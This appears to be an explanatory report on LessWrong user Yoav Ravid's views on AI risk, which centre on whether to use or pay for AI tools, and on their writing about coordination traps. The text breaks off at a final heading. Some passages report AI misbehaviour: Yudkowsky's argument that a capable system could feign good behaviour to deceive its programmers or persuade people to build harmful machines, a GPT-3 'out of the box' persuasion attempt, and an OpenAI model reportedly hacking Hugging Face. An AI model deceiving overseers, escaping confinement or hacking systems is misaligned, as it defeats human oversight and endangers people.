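# Yoav Ravid's views on AI risk and alignment on LessWrong

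## Who is Yoav Ravid, and how much have they written about AI risk?

Yoav Ravid writes on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and AI risk. Most of Ravid's work there concerns governance, economic mechanisms and rationality. Only one post on their profile has AI in its title: *How can I use AI without increasing AI-risk?*, a short question from November 2023 about whether someone who worries about the technology can still use it responsibly.

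### LessWrong and its formats

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began writing in 2006 about how to make one's beliefs more accurate. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 and at first filled it with the Sequences, a long series of daily essays. LessWrong describes itself as a community for improving reasoning and decision-making, and its team welcomes posts on practically any topic. AI comes up constantly there, partly because Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, and many early readers came for both reasoning and AI. The LessWrong team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for researchers, and everything posted there appears on LessWrong too. A user can still write on LessWrong for years about voting systems or passwords without addressing AI.

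A post on LessWrong is an essay with its own title and page. A question is a post that asks readers for answers, and a comment is a reply under somebody's post. Quick takes are short posts collected on one page per user, also called a shortform. The EA Forum, a related effective altruism site with the same formats, describes them as "exploratory, draft-stage, rough, and off-the-cuff thoughts". Only the page's owner can start a thread on it, but anyone can reply.

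These formats show an author's views to different degrees. An essay usually argues for a position. Any premises an asker states outright in a question also count as the asker's views, but the answers reflect the views of the people who wrote them.

Votes are even weaker evidence. The LessWrong team asks users to upvote what they want to see more of, which can include things they think are wrong. Users with more karma (points earned from votes) also cast heavier votes, so a score of 18 does not mean that 18 people approved. Comments later gained a separate vote for agreement, but the site shows totals without voters' names, so nobody can look up what Ravid upvoted.

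When Ravid thanks another user, it is easy to mistake courtesy for agreement. On their quick takes page, Ravid once thanked a user for recommending an app but declined the recommendation. An explicit statement is better evidence of agreement, as when Ravid wrote under one of their essays that a commenter was correct.

### AI alignment and the case for extinction risk

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It arises because developers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. They choose a measure of success, run a process that adjusts the model's parameters until it scores well, and then test the result. A model that scores well may still have learned something other than what its developers wanted, and the difference may show only in situations that training did not cover. People can fix such a failure in a weak system. When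 the system is more capable than the people who would have to fix it, the concerns include extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans.

Two assumptions do much of the work in the usual argument. Orthogonality is the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not care about people. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals, whatever they are, give a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), takes both for granted and argues that humanity is on course to fail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking.)

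Yudkowsky first argues that AI can far exceed human ability. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He argues that a system far above human level could do enormous damage through an ordinary internet connection. In his example, it emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the results, which assemble into tiny machines. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but a failure at this level would kill the people who should learn from it, so alignment has to work on the "first critical try".

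Yudkowsky argues that practice on weaker AI systems is of limited help because some problems appear only in stronger ones. For example, a system can't behave well in order to deceive its programmers until it is clever enough to think of doing so. He also argues that cautious developers can't solve the problem by declining to build powerful systems, because computing hardware is everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

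He does not think alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He also sets a low standard for success, and would accept a powerful and useful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

Many people who work on alignment reject the conclusion. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5% replied to a podcast interview, disputing Yudkowsky's arguments one at a time. Other critics on the forum thought the "first critical try" framing understated how much developers can learn from non-critical tries. They also accused Yudkowsky of sliding from "this approach does not obviously work" to "nothing will work in time". Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from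 weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and the two sides interpret the same experience with existing models differently.

One can also accept the danger but dispute how urgent it is. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously could cause the feared harms much earlier than any rogue system, and that other AI risks are as important and more urgent. This argument is about what to work on first and doesn't change the probability of extinction.

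### The dispute of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were among that year's frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time.

Yudkowsky replied in Time magazine that six months was nowhere near enough. He called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone may use for training, to be lowered over the years as algorithms improve. He wanted all GPUs (the chips developers use to train their models) to be tracked if sold. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

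LessWrong users disagreed about this. One supporter broadly agreed but preferred a conditional commitment, under which companies and countries would stop only if a critical mass of the others did. An opponent who put the risk of ruin at about 1% feared that restrictions would delay life-extending medicine and lead to hundreds of millions of deaths or more. Another doubted that people would learn much during a pause, since engineers learn by building things and watching them fail. The reply was that safety depends on good regulation as well as good engineering, and that governments need years to get regulation right.

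The underlying disagreement in these exchanges was about how hard alignment is. If it is easy, a pause causes deaths and gains nothing. If people cannot solve it at all, a temporary pause only delays catastrophe. A pause is worthwhile if alignment is difficult but careful people with enough time can manage it, and the participants differed widely on how likely that is.

The argument continued after that year. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai complained that some people had changed their minds about pausing AI without publicly acknowledging their earlier mistakes. Dai thinks that even dangers other than an AI takeover, such as concentration of power, may be impossible to control without a pause lasting decades.

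Ravid posted their question eight months after the open letter, to readers who had been through all this, which helps explain the views those readers brought to it. The timing is not evidence that Ravid favoured or opposed a pause, or shared anyone's estimate of the danger.

### Ravid's profile and posts

Ravid says their main interest is "economic and governance mechanisms" and their secondary interest is education. They are also writing a book about liberalism. They say they care about other core LessWrong subjects too, "like rationality, epistemology, ethics, evolution, and cryptography", but don't list AI. Since AI is a far bigger topic on the forum than cryptography, the omission is some evidence about Ravid's priorities. It is hardly any evidence about their opinions, because the list only gives examples and people often hold firm views on subjects they wouldn't call an interest.

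Ravid considers *Building Blocks of Politics* (2021) their best essay. It is an overview of selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed to explain how rulers keep power by rewarding the supporters they need. In their model, the selectorate is the people who have some influence over who leads, and the winning coalition is the supporters the leader must satisfy to stay in power. A leader with a small coalition can buy its loyalty with private rewards. As the coalition grows, private rewards become too expensive, and the leader does better by spending on public goods that benefit everyone.

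Ravid opens with the example of Leopold II, who presided over liberal reforms in Belgium but ran the Congo through forced labour and atrocity. The theory attributes the contrast to the different coalitions Leopold had to satisfy rather than to his character.

Several other essays also deal with the design of rules. *Thoughts on Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (2022) is about a scheme that refunds backers and pays them a bonus when a campaign fails. *Multi-Winner 3-2-1 Voting* (2023) takes a voting method in which people rate each candidate good, OK or bad, and applies it to elections with more than one winner. LessWrong files *How to solve the argument about what the algorithm should do* (2021) under mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good collective outcome.

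Among Ravid's posts on rationality, *A sketch of 'Simulacra Levels and their Interactions'* (2020) discusses a theory popular on the forum about how statements drift from describing reality towards signalling allegiance. *What is the next level of rationality?* (2023) appeared two weeks after the AI question and received more than twice as many points.

A copy of Ravid's profile dated 14 December 2025 lists 20 posts, dating from July 2019 to December 2024. Seven are questions, including three from the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. Ten are other posts Ravid wrote, and the remaining three are an open thread, a link to someone else's article and the page that holds the quick takes. The site estimates that the AI question takes one minute to read and the selectorate essay 49 minutes. The question has 18 points and six comments, and the essay has 86 points.

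The list of 20 entries may be incomplete. This copy comes from GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, which appears to split users' lists into pages of 20, so it could well be only the first page. The list runs from newest to oldest, so any missing entries would date from July 2019 or earlier, more than three years before GPT-4 and the events of 2023.

The same ordering indicates that Ravid published no posts in 2025 before mid-December. Whether they published any in 2026 is unclear, because a copy of their Alignment Forum profile from 30 May 2026 has no list of posts. It has the same self-description and one short comment without its context.

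### The missing comments

The bigger gap is in the comments. A user's karma is the total points on their posts and comments. Ravid had 3,584 karma in December 2025, and the 20 entries on the list add up to 402. Unless Ravid wrote some very popular posts before mid-2019, nearly nine-tenths of their karma came from comments, including quick takes.

Archives preserve only a fraction of the rest. One copy of the quick takes page has 101 comments, including other people's replies, and several are cut off. The December 2025 list gives the total as 123. None of the legible quick takes is about AI risk. Ravid also has eight comments on the EA Forum, none of which states a view on AI.

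Comments under other people's LessWrong posts are the hardest to trace, because archived threads often lack commenters' names. A search for Ravid's name would miss any remarks on AI they may have made in such threads. Even in the thread under Ravid's own AI question, a reader has to work out from context which replies are theirs.

The live site is more complete than the archived profiles. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Benito announced a profile feature that marks each of a user's posts and comments with a small diamond, showing up to 250 posts and 500 comments before the reader has to click for more. The archived profiles lack this feature, and we can't tell from the surviving copies whether Ravid wrote a lot about AI in the comments it would show or almost nothing.

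## Can a person use AI tools without adding to AI risk?

In the question, posted on 28 November 2023, Ravid wrote that they barely used AI tools, mainly because they had developed "some sort of revulsion" to them. Ravid associated the tools with the harms and risks they bring, but also thought that people who refuse to use AI would become less and less productive and fall behind.

Ravid also worried that if people concerned about AI risk limit themselves while everyone else carries on, influence will shift away from those who care about safety. Ravid called this a "personal responsibility vortex". They hoped people could instead use the tools responsibly, without increasing the harms and risks, and asked readers how to do it.

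Ravid's revulsion explains their habits, but they didn't offer it as a reason for anyone else to avoid AI. The vortex, if it is real, is a reason for worried people to start using AI.

### The personal responsibility vortex

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 people have equal influence over AI development and 10 of them worry about extinction risk. If only the other 90 use AI tools, and the tools raise each user's influence by half, the worried group's share of the total influence falls from 10% to 10/145, or about 7%. If the tools triple each user's influence, the share falls to 10/280, which is under 4%.

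These are one-off losses, but the word "vortex" suggests a loss that feeds on itself. Ravid didn't say what would drive it. One possible driver is a network externality, in which one person's use of a technology changes its value for others. Dix (2026), in *The Abomination of AI*, argues that such effects create feedback loops in AI that lead to runaway growth and monopoly. If abstaining gets harder as more colleagues use AI, each person who gives in makes it harder for the rest. This resembles a Moloch dynamic, a competition in which everyone gives up something of value to keep up and all end up worse off.

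The vortex gives someone worried about AI risk a reason to use AI only if the tools raise their productivity, they spend the gain on safety, and the benefit outweighs the harm of supporting AI developers as a customer. Ravid stated only the first premise, and qualified it with "it seems".

Dix warns that productivity gains may be temporary and that users could become locked into "buy-now-pay-later" technology. Temporary gains could still shift the balance of power while they last, so this weakens the argument only slightly.

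The premise about safety is weaker. An accountant who worries about extinction and uses AI to finish the books an hour early hasn't helped make AI safer unless they do something useful with the hour. The premise fits people who work on alignment much better. The LessWrong user carado argues that AI tools should be more accessible to alignment people than to the general public, and that OpenAI's worst mistake was to turn its models into a popular product. But carado also points out that people can use a controllable AI tool to help build a more dangerous system.

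Even alignment researchers may not put the gain to good use. In *All of RHollerith's Comments + Replies*, RHollerith claims that most careers in technical alignment speed up AI without any offsetting benefit. Another user, Knight Lee, disagreed, putting spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion and on capabilities at $200 billion. Lee argued that a company adding equal effort to both should therefore speed up safety more. RHollerith replied that alignment is a much harder problem than capabilities and that more money offers very little hope. If RHollerith is right, the vortex is no reason for alignment researchers to use AI. It could still be a reason for people campaigning to shut down the leading companies, an approach RHollerith considers more hopeful.

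### Danger from the tools themselves

In one of two answers to Ravid, a user wrote that safety testers generally agreed GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed hints of the capabilities that could threaten humanity, but not enough to pose a significant danger. Ingenious scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps) might make them more dangerous, though the user thought this unlikely. They advised Ravid not to worry much about ordinary use of that year's models, and said anyone who wanted to be extra cautious could stick to GPT-3.5.

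The user limited this reassurance to the models of 2023, and it no longer holds for the most advanced models. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that AI systems have already shown they can hack effectively, and that Anthropic is visibly worried about bioterrorism. In July 2026, Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* described a recent episode in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Asking a chatbot to tidy up an email still doesn't create these dangers, but people who give an AI agent access to their accounts have more to think about than they did in 2023.

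Ravid replied that they were worried about helping the companies that develop the tools, not about danger from the tool itself. They also worried about adding to the pressure to use AI, which would help those companies even more. The reply is almost certainly Ravid's, since it begins "My problem" and corrects a misreading of the question.

This reply shows Ravid's concern more clearly than the original question does. On this view, even a harmless chatbot would be a problem if its revenue and popularity funded a dangerous successor. Ravid then edited the reply to say that the user's other answer had addressed the concern, which could mean that the answer convinced Ravid or only that it was relevant.

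### Data and money

The person who gave the other answer suggested turning off chat history, or telling the company not to use one's data, so that the company doesn't train on one's conversations. Somebody else in the thread recommended the free version of ChatGPT 3.5 with history off, for the same reason.

When they wrote, anyone who used this setting to withhold their data also lost their saved chats, because a single switch controlled both history and training, according to an April 2023 report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Offers New Privacy Options for ChatGPT*. The advice still works, with some limits. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT*, the company may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, and opting out protects only new conversations. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business products. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, it does train by default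 on the chats of people who haven't logged in, so using ChatGPT without an account doesn't keep one's data out of training.

Following this advice probably makes little difference to AI risk. The user who gave it pointed out that the web already holds a vast amount of training data, and that never posting anything online would help similarly. By that reasoning, Ravid's public essays and private chats may be equally useful to developers.

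The user wrote that people widely assumed the companies were selling access below cost. If so, a heavy subscriber would cost a company more than they paid. For example, if each request costs the company one cent to answer, it loses money on a $20-a-month subscriber who makes more than 2,000 requests in a month.

People no longer take that assumption for granted. In *Are OpenAI and Anthropic losing money on inference?*, a forum discussion from August 2025, one participant asked whether either company was probably losing money on inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Another said no, but also thought a central premise of the article under discussion was off by a factor of more than 100. *Unit economics vs the singularity* predicts that if smaller, cheaper models catch up in performance, competition will push prices down to the cost of computing. A typical customer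 would then bring in little profit or loss.

A company can also earn money on every answer and still lose money overall, because training new models is expensive. So OpenAI's or Anthropic's total losses don't show that any particular subscriber costs the company more than they pay.

Trying to cost an AI company money by using its product heavily is too close to supporting it, because investors pay for growth. A heavy user who costs OpenAI $10 a month still counts as an active customer, and OpenAI can use that customer to raise far more than $10 from investors.

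### The delay strategy

The longest answer came from a user who considered extinction the worst harm and noted that Ravid hadn't said which harms worried them most. This user gave no money to OpenAI or similar companies, and would choose an open-source model if they had to use AI. The user expected that paid services would eventually become so good that they would have to pay to compete, but planned to delay this as long as possible. They also kept any use of AI secret to avoid adding to the field's reputation for usefulness, except from people worried enough to vote for shutting the whole field down.

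Ravid thanked the user, said that this "sounds like a good strategy", and agreed that extinction risk is the worst harm. That agreement doesn't show how likely Ravid thought extinction was. The user also described the strategy as a way of keeping some dignity in a civilization that isn't acting as if it wants to survive. Ravid's approval of the strategy doesn't imply that they shared this pessimism, and the thread doesn't show whether Ravid adopted any part of the strategy.

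To illustrate the case for delay, the user supposed that OpenAI would need four generations of products to become very successful and profitable, with GPT-4 as the first, and that each generation would matter equally to the outcome. On those assumptions, someone who pays only for the fourth withholds 75% of the support they could have given. That support includes revenue and the evidence of demand that OpenAI can show investors. The user compared this to Apple, saying that the iMac was far better than the first Macintosh, but that every major launch in between mattered about equally to the company's eventual success.

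The 75% figure depends on weighting the generations equally. If each generation matters twice as much as the one before, the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, totaling 15, and skipping the first three withholds 7/15, or about 47%. If each matters three times as much as the one before, skipping the first three withholds 13/40, or about 33%. The weights could also decrease over time, since a young company may need its first customers most. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, skipping the first three withholds 14/15, or about 93%.

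The user also claimed that they would lose little productivity by waiting, because the fourth generation would be so good. This requires very fast improvement. If usefulness doubles with each generation, a person who uses only the fourth gets 8/15 of the total benefit, or about 53%. If it grows tenfold each time, they get 90%. Open-source models could make up part of the difference in the meantime. But if people pay in proportion to how useful the product is, the person who waits loses the same share of the benefit as they withhold in support, which removes most of the strategy's appeal.

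Delay also makes less sense now by the user's own standard. They wanted to withhold support until OpenAI was so successful that nothing they did could have any effect. Dubach reports in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that OpenAI closed a $110 billion funding round in February 2026 at an $840 billion valuation. Whether or not the company is profitable, it no longer needs early customers to prove that people want its product.

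Keeping one's AI use secret is the only suggestion in the thread that addresses Ravid's worry about pressure on other people. Publicity may well matter more than subscriptions. One LessWrong commenter guessed that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. But if a worker secretly uses AI and produces twice as much, their employer may still come to expect that output from everyone, and colleagues will feel the pressure without knowing where it came from.

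### Free and open-weight models

Ravid followed up by asking how to use open-source models. The person who replied had never used a state-of-the-art model, but knew that many people were running LLaMA, a model from Meta, on their own hardware, such as Apple computers and desktops with powerful graphics chips.

Hobbyists could already do this. Willison (2023), in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, described running a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on a laptop. Storing each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, shrank the model to about 4 gigabytes. In November 2026 Willison posted about running a much larger model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop. At the same compression, 27 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes.

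The delay strategy was written in the expectation that paid services would make open-source models futile, probably soon. That hasn't happened. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and have been for several years. Artzi describes what looked in July 2026 like a major step by Chinese open models towards closing the gap. The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary laptop, but people can rent access to them. Dubach notes that the intermediary OpenRouter offers more than 400 models and takes under five minutes to set up. The delay strategy also included a wish for a paid service that could be trusted not to advance the state of the art. A company that only hosts other people's open-weight models comes close.

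A person who downloads a free model pays nothing but may still help the developer's strategy. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed releasing a model that people could run at home. Altman told the board that the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

Some people who worry about AI also consider open-weight models more dangerous than closed ones. Zvi writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. Astral Codex Ten presents human misuse as a greater concern than a takeover by these models, since stronger closed models would give about six months' warning. Running an existing model on a laptop to edit an essay adds very little to either danger. Praising open-weight models in public might add more, so the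 advice to keep quiet applies here too.

### Does one customer matter?

Many people who worry about AI pay for it anyway. An EA Forum post from March 2023, *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, calls OpenAI's conduct reckless but doesn't recommend that worried people avoid paying. It argues that $20 a month isn't much to a company that spends hundreds of millions on training, though "it is something". In a LessWrong discussion of the same subscription, one commenter thought the effect would be minimal even if everyone with similar concerns paid. Another was uneasy about giving OpenAI money and planned to subscribe for a single month.

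A year's subscription at that price costs $240, only about one part in 460 million of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February 2026. If 100,000 worried people cancelled, the company would lose $24 million a year, or about 0.02% of that round.

But a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large. Suppose that OpenAI's work raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and that the harm is proportional to the company's funding. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, and the subscription's share, one part in 460 million, is about 0.17 of a death. Few people would accept that much harm in exchange for a year of help with emails. The figure is certainly too high, because one funding round is only part of what the company spends and because investors may replace lost revenue. Still, someone who believes the risk is substantial can't dismiss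 the subscription's effect just because the company is large.

The answer depends mainly on how much of the money investors would replace. RHollerith relays an argument from Jim Miller, another LessWrong user, that selling shares does little good because traders looking for a profit will buy them and restore the price. Subscriptions are different because nobody else buys the one that a worried person turned down. But a company with $110 billion in new capital is unlikely to cut its research over a few missing customers, so the real effect is probably much smaller than the proportional one.

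Donating as much to safety work as one spends on AI tools seems better in theory than abstaining from them. By Knight Lee's figures, a dollar is 2,000 times as large a share of safety spending as of capabilities spending. The donation would therefore more than cancel the harm if safety work does even a little good per dollar, but RHollerith doubts that it does.

For Ravid's problem, this means a person's work matters more than their subscription. Someone whose job affects AI safety could easily do more good with a better tool than their $240 a year does harm. A person who would use the tool only for convenience has no such benefit to offset the harm, so using an open-weight model without advertising it is still good advice for them.

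## What do Ravid's other writings say about AI, existential risk and coordination?

Apart from the 2023 question, Ravid's surviving writing has little about AI and much more about why people fail to cooperate. The archived threads found so far contain no comments by Ravid on how hard alignment is, when powerful AI will arrive, whether to pause, how to regulate AI or how the AI companies behave.

### Passing remarks on AI and extinction

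One comment by Ravid survives in another user's AI thread, Sotala's (2020) *Collection of GPT-3 results*, which gathered examples of what people had done with OpenAI's new language model, such as producing working code from plain descriptions. The user cousin_it asked whether anyone had tried to get GPT-3 to talk itself "out of the box", a reference to an old worry on the forum that an AI confined to an isolated computer could persuade a human to release it. Ravid replied that they had seen an attempt on the subreddit of Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with LessWrong users. cousin_it thanked them and called it very impressive.

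Ravid was evidently following experiments with GPT-3 and understood the reference, but didn't say whether the attempt worried them. The same short comment appears without context on their Alignment Forum profile, so the profile adds no evidence about this.

On the EA Forum, Ravid once pointed a user to an article by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. The article combined the probabilities of separate existential risks into a single figure. Ravid wasn't sure it fully answered the user's point, and gave no estimate of their own.

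### A new name for Moloch

Scott Alexander named the Moloch dynamic in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, borrowing the figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. LessWrong's wiki entry *Moloch* gives the example of scientists who spend ever more time on grant applications to keep up with each other. They all lose the time without gaining any grant money, and anyone who stops is soon out of a job. Ravid made the latest edit to the archived version on 18 December 2023, three weeks after asking the AI question. Other users also edit the wiki, so the wording isn't necessarily Ravid's.

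In a later quick take, Ravid looked for a plainer name for the dynamic called "Moloch". Their suggestions included "Mutual Sacrifice Trap", "Mutual Sacrifice Equilibrium", "Sacrifice Race" and "Sacrifice Competition". Adding "collective" would signal that many parties are involved and find it hard to coordinate their way out. Ravid thought "Moloch" conveyed how the dynamic feels well but was ambiguous, and said that talk of a biblical deity really throws newcomers off.

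The following example isn't Ravid's. Two rival companies, A and B, each have a costly safeguard. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **A drops it** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps its safeguard, A gets 4 by dropping its own and only 3 by keeping it. If B drops its safeguard, A gets 0 by dropping its own and −1 by keeping it. So A does better by dropping its safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 0, although they could have had 3 each by keeping their safeguards. If only one company then restores its safeguard, it gets −1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own choice.

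The personal responsibility vortex in Ravid's AI question puts cautious people in the same position as the company with −1. Ravid didn't make this connection in the quick take, which doesn't mention a specific industry.

Nathan Helm-Burger, another user, objected to the word "sacrifice" because it implies a knowing, deliberate choice. He thought such races lack this intention, and that parties often take the first step towards escape when they recognise the pattern. His objection has some merit, since a company may let a safeguard decay without ever deciding to. But there is good precedent for the word. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wilberg, 2025) quotes a summary from Alexander's essay in which one agent gets ahead by "sacrificing a common value" and its competitors must follow. Recognising the pattern also isn't enough to escape it, since both companies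 in the example can study the table and still end up with 0.

Helm-Burger also thought the core of the problem was negative-sum competition, in which the losses outweigh the gains. He pointed out that one party can still gain if the other loses more. In the example, when only A drops its safeguard, A gains 1 and B loses 4, so the total falls from 6 to 3. Ravid replied, "Yeah, I think I agree with this", and asked for a name that captured it.

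That agreement does not quite fit the definition Ravid had quoted from Alexander, under which everyone ends up worse off in absolute terms. Both accounts apply if B can respond by dropping its own safeguard. If B goes bankrupt first, A keeps its gain, so only Helm-Burger's account applies.

Another user suggested that the problem was focusing too much on a few visible measures and too little on values that are harder to notice. Ravid answered that the two of them seemed to understand "Moloch" quite differently, and took this as another reason to find a new name.

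A user called Legionnaire posted a list of names in the thread, produced with a language model. Ravid welcomed it and picked "Sacrificial Spiral" as their favourite. Helm-Burger posted suggestions from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which dates his reply to June 2024 or later. Ravid's enthusiasm doesn't show that their view of AI risk had changed, since someone else had used the model, and a person can like its suggestions and still worry about supporting AI companies.

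### Getting out of the trap

In the example, a penalty of more than 1 for dropping the safeguard would solve the problem. With a penalty of 2, a company that drops its safeguard gets 2 instead of 4 if its rival keeps its own, and −2 instead of 0 if its rival doesn't, so keeping the safeguard is better in both cases. But somebody has to impose the penalty, and people may prefer to leave that to others.

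One remedy is to punish those who fail to punish. In a quick take, Ravid observed that this principle, taken to its limit, becomes "If you're not with me, then you're my enemy". Helm-Burger replied that this follows only if the punishment stays at full strength, and suggested that it might fall to 40% for the first person who fails to punish, 15% for the next and 3% after that. Ravid seems to be warning about where enforcement can lead, but didn't say whether they oppose milder versions.

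Ravid has also looked for voluntary solutions. The *Moloch* page lists a question they posted in February 2019, asking whether anyone was building a website for assurance contracts, in which people promise to do something only if enough others promise too. Each company in the example could pledge to keep its safeguard if the other did the same. (The question is missing from the archived list of Ravid's 20 posts, which confirms that the list is incomplete.)

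This would remove the fear of being left with −1, but each company would still be tempted to break its word to get 4. The wiki entry makes the same point about scientists who promise to limit their grant writing. An assurance contract therefore works here only if the parties can enforce it.

One supporter of an AI pause proposed something like an assurance contract, in which companies and countries would stop only if a critical mass of others did. Ravid's interest in assurance contracts doesn't show that they would support this proposal. Someone can like the mechanism and still think a pause is unnecessary or impossible to verify.

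### Petrov Day and threats to destroy the world

Petrov Day honours Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile alarm to be false. LessWrong has marked the day with games involving a button that can take down the site. In 2024, the site showed users a big red button the day before, with an invitation to opt in.

Ravid first wrote that not pressing the button seemed like the responsible choice, since nobody could destroy the site if everyone left it alone. But taking part also appealed to them as a game and a chance to test themselves. After a user named Dagon reported that the button asked people to confirm they wanted to join a "social deception game", Ravid pressed it.

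Ravid had been stricter in undated comments on the EA Forum about a similar button that came with launch codes, calling pressing it "something you just don't do", even with a site administrator's permission. Ravid thought the number of people who pressed it was evidence of negligence or impulsiveness, not malice. The two positions are compatible because the 2024 button only signed people up for a game.

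The 2024 thread then turned to what anyone could do with the power to destroy the world. Shankar Sivarajan suggested using it to create a better one. Ravid asked how, and Milan W supposed one could blackmail powerful people into doing good. Ravid called this "a terrible strategy" because the threat wouldn't be credible, since the person making it wants to improve the world, not destroy it. Anything that made the threat credible, such as a mechanism that commits the person in advance, would risk destroying the world.

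Some made-up numbers illustrate why. Suppose the person values the world as it is at 100, an improved world at 110 and a destroyed world at 0. If the powerful refuse to cooperate, the person must choose between keeping the world as it is and destroying it, and will back down. Knowing this, the powerful can ignore the threat. An automatic device would remove the option of backing down, but it would be worth installing only if the chance of compliance were above 100/110, or about 91%. Even at 95%, the person would be accepting a 5% chance of ending the world for a modest improvement.

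One user replied that the strategy could work as a precaution against existential risk, because the threat could be credible if the target is planning something that might itself destroy the world. They added that they weren't endorsing it for humans in the real world. Their name is missing from the archived page, but they were presumably neither Ravid, whose argument the reply disputes, nor Milan W, who answered "I agree". No response from Ravid survives.

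The exception applies only if the person making the threat thinks the target's project is almost certain to destroy the world, and so has little to lose by carrying out the threat. If the project has a 30% chance of destroying the world, leaving it alone is worth 70 on the same scale and carrying out the threat is still worth 0, so the person would still back down. The project's danger does make an automatic device easier to justify, since the chance of compliance would need to exceed only 70% instead of 91%.

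No one in this exchange mentioned AI. Ravid's argument doesn't apply to narrower threats, such as Yudkowsky's proposal that states be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. A government might well prefer bombing the data centre to leaving it alone, which would make the threat credible. This doesn't show whether Ravid would support such a threat.

### The book on liberalism

Ravid announced their book, *Mechanisms of Liberty*, in the December 2024 post *I'm Writing a Book About Liberalism*. They had spent a year on it, mostly on research, and had written 15,000 words. Ravid starts from the claim that people have no right to coerce others because their capacities are limited, and that they therefore have a right to equal liberty. Ravid argues that liberal principles are correct but that societies have misunderstood them and implemented them badly.

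In response to requests for more detail, Ravid added a list of 13 topics they planned to discuss or look into, including coordination problems, network monopolies, taxation and choosing officials by lot. AI isn't on the list, but the list may be incomplete, since Ravid describes the book as spanning more than 20 subjects.

One planned topic in *I'm Writing a Book About Liberalism* is deadlock, or Moloch, which Ravid counts as a third way for people to lack liberty, besides chaos and tyranny. Ravid didn't explain this further, but the example of the two companies may illustrate it. No tyrant forces either company to drop its safeguard, and neither attacks the other, but they still can't get the outcome both prefer, so in that sense they aren't free.

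AI developers who would like to slow down but fear their competitors would fit this description. A law that made every developer slow down would end the deadlock, but by coercion, which Ravid's starting point counts against. Someone could therefore use the same book to argue for the law as a cure for deadlock or against it as a step towards tyranny.

The first topic on the list is the importance of political experimentation. In an earlier quick take, Ravid looked for someone to talk to about Experimentalism, their name for a philosophy of political change. They hoped it would go beyond progressivism and conservatism, and thought many people already leaned towards it without a name for it.

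This doesn't imply that Ravid favours learning about AI by trial and error. A city that tries a bad voting system can replace it at the next election, but Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the first critical try. Someone committed to experimentation could accept that argument and treat AI as an exception, or reject it and want more experiments.

### Choosing one's own algorithm

*How to solve the argument about what the algorithm should do*, from January 2021, is about recommender algorithms, which select the posts and videos people see. Ravid thought the real problem was that each site gave its users only one algorithm, and that arguments about how to design these algorithms missed this. Ravid proposed letting anyone write an algorithm and upload it for others to choose, through something like a browser add-on store. Under the proposal, the law would require Facebook, YouTube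 and other large companies to offer this and to show posts in chronological order by default, with their own algorithm as one option among many.

One commenter worried that people would choose feeds that polarised them further. Ravid was optimistic but admitted that the pessimists had a point. Ravid still didn't want their own choice of algorithms restricted just because other people might choose harmful ones. Another commenter asked why companies would agree to something that could cost them advertising revenue. Ravid said they had proposed a law for this reason, and that it should cover only sites that dominate their market through network effects.

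The post doesn't address the risk that a dangerous AI model could harm people who never chose to use it. It discusses the choice of a feed, and a bad choice there mostly harms the person who makes it. Its arguments could also be read as supporting conflicting AI policies. Ravid's defence of user choice might suggest support for open-weight models, while their willingness to regulate dominant companies might suggest support for strict rules on frontier developers.

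### The dialogues with lsusr

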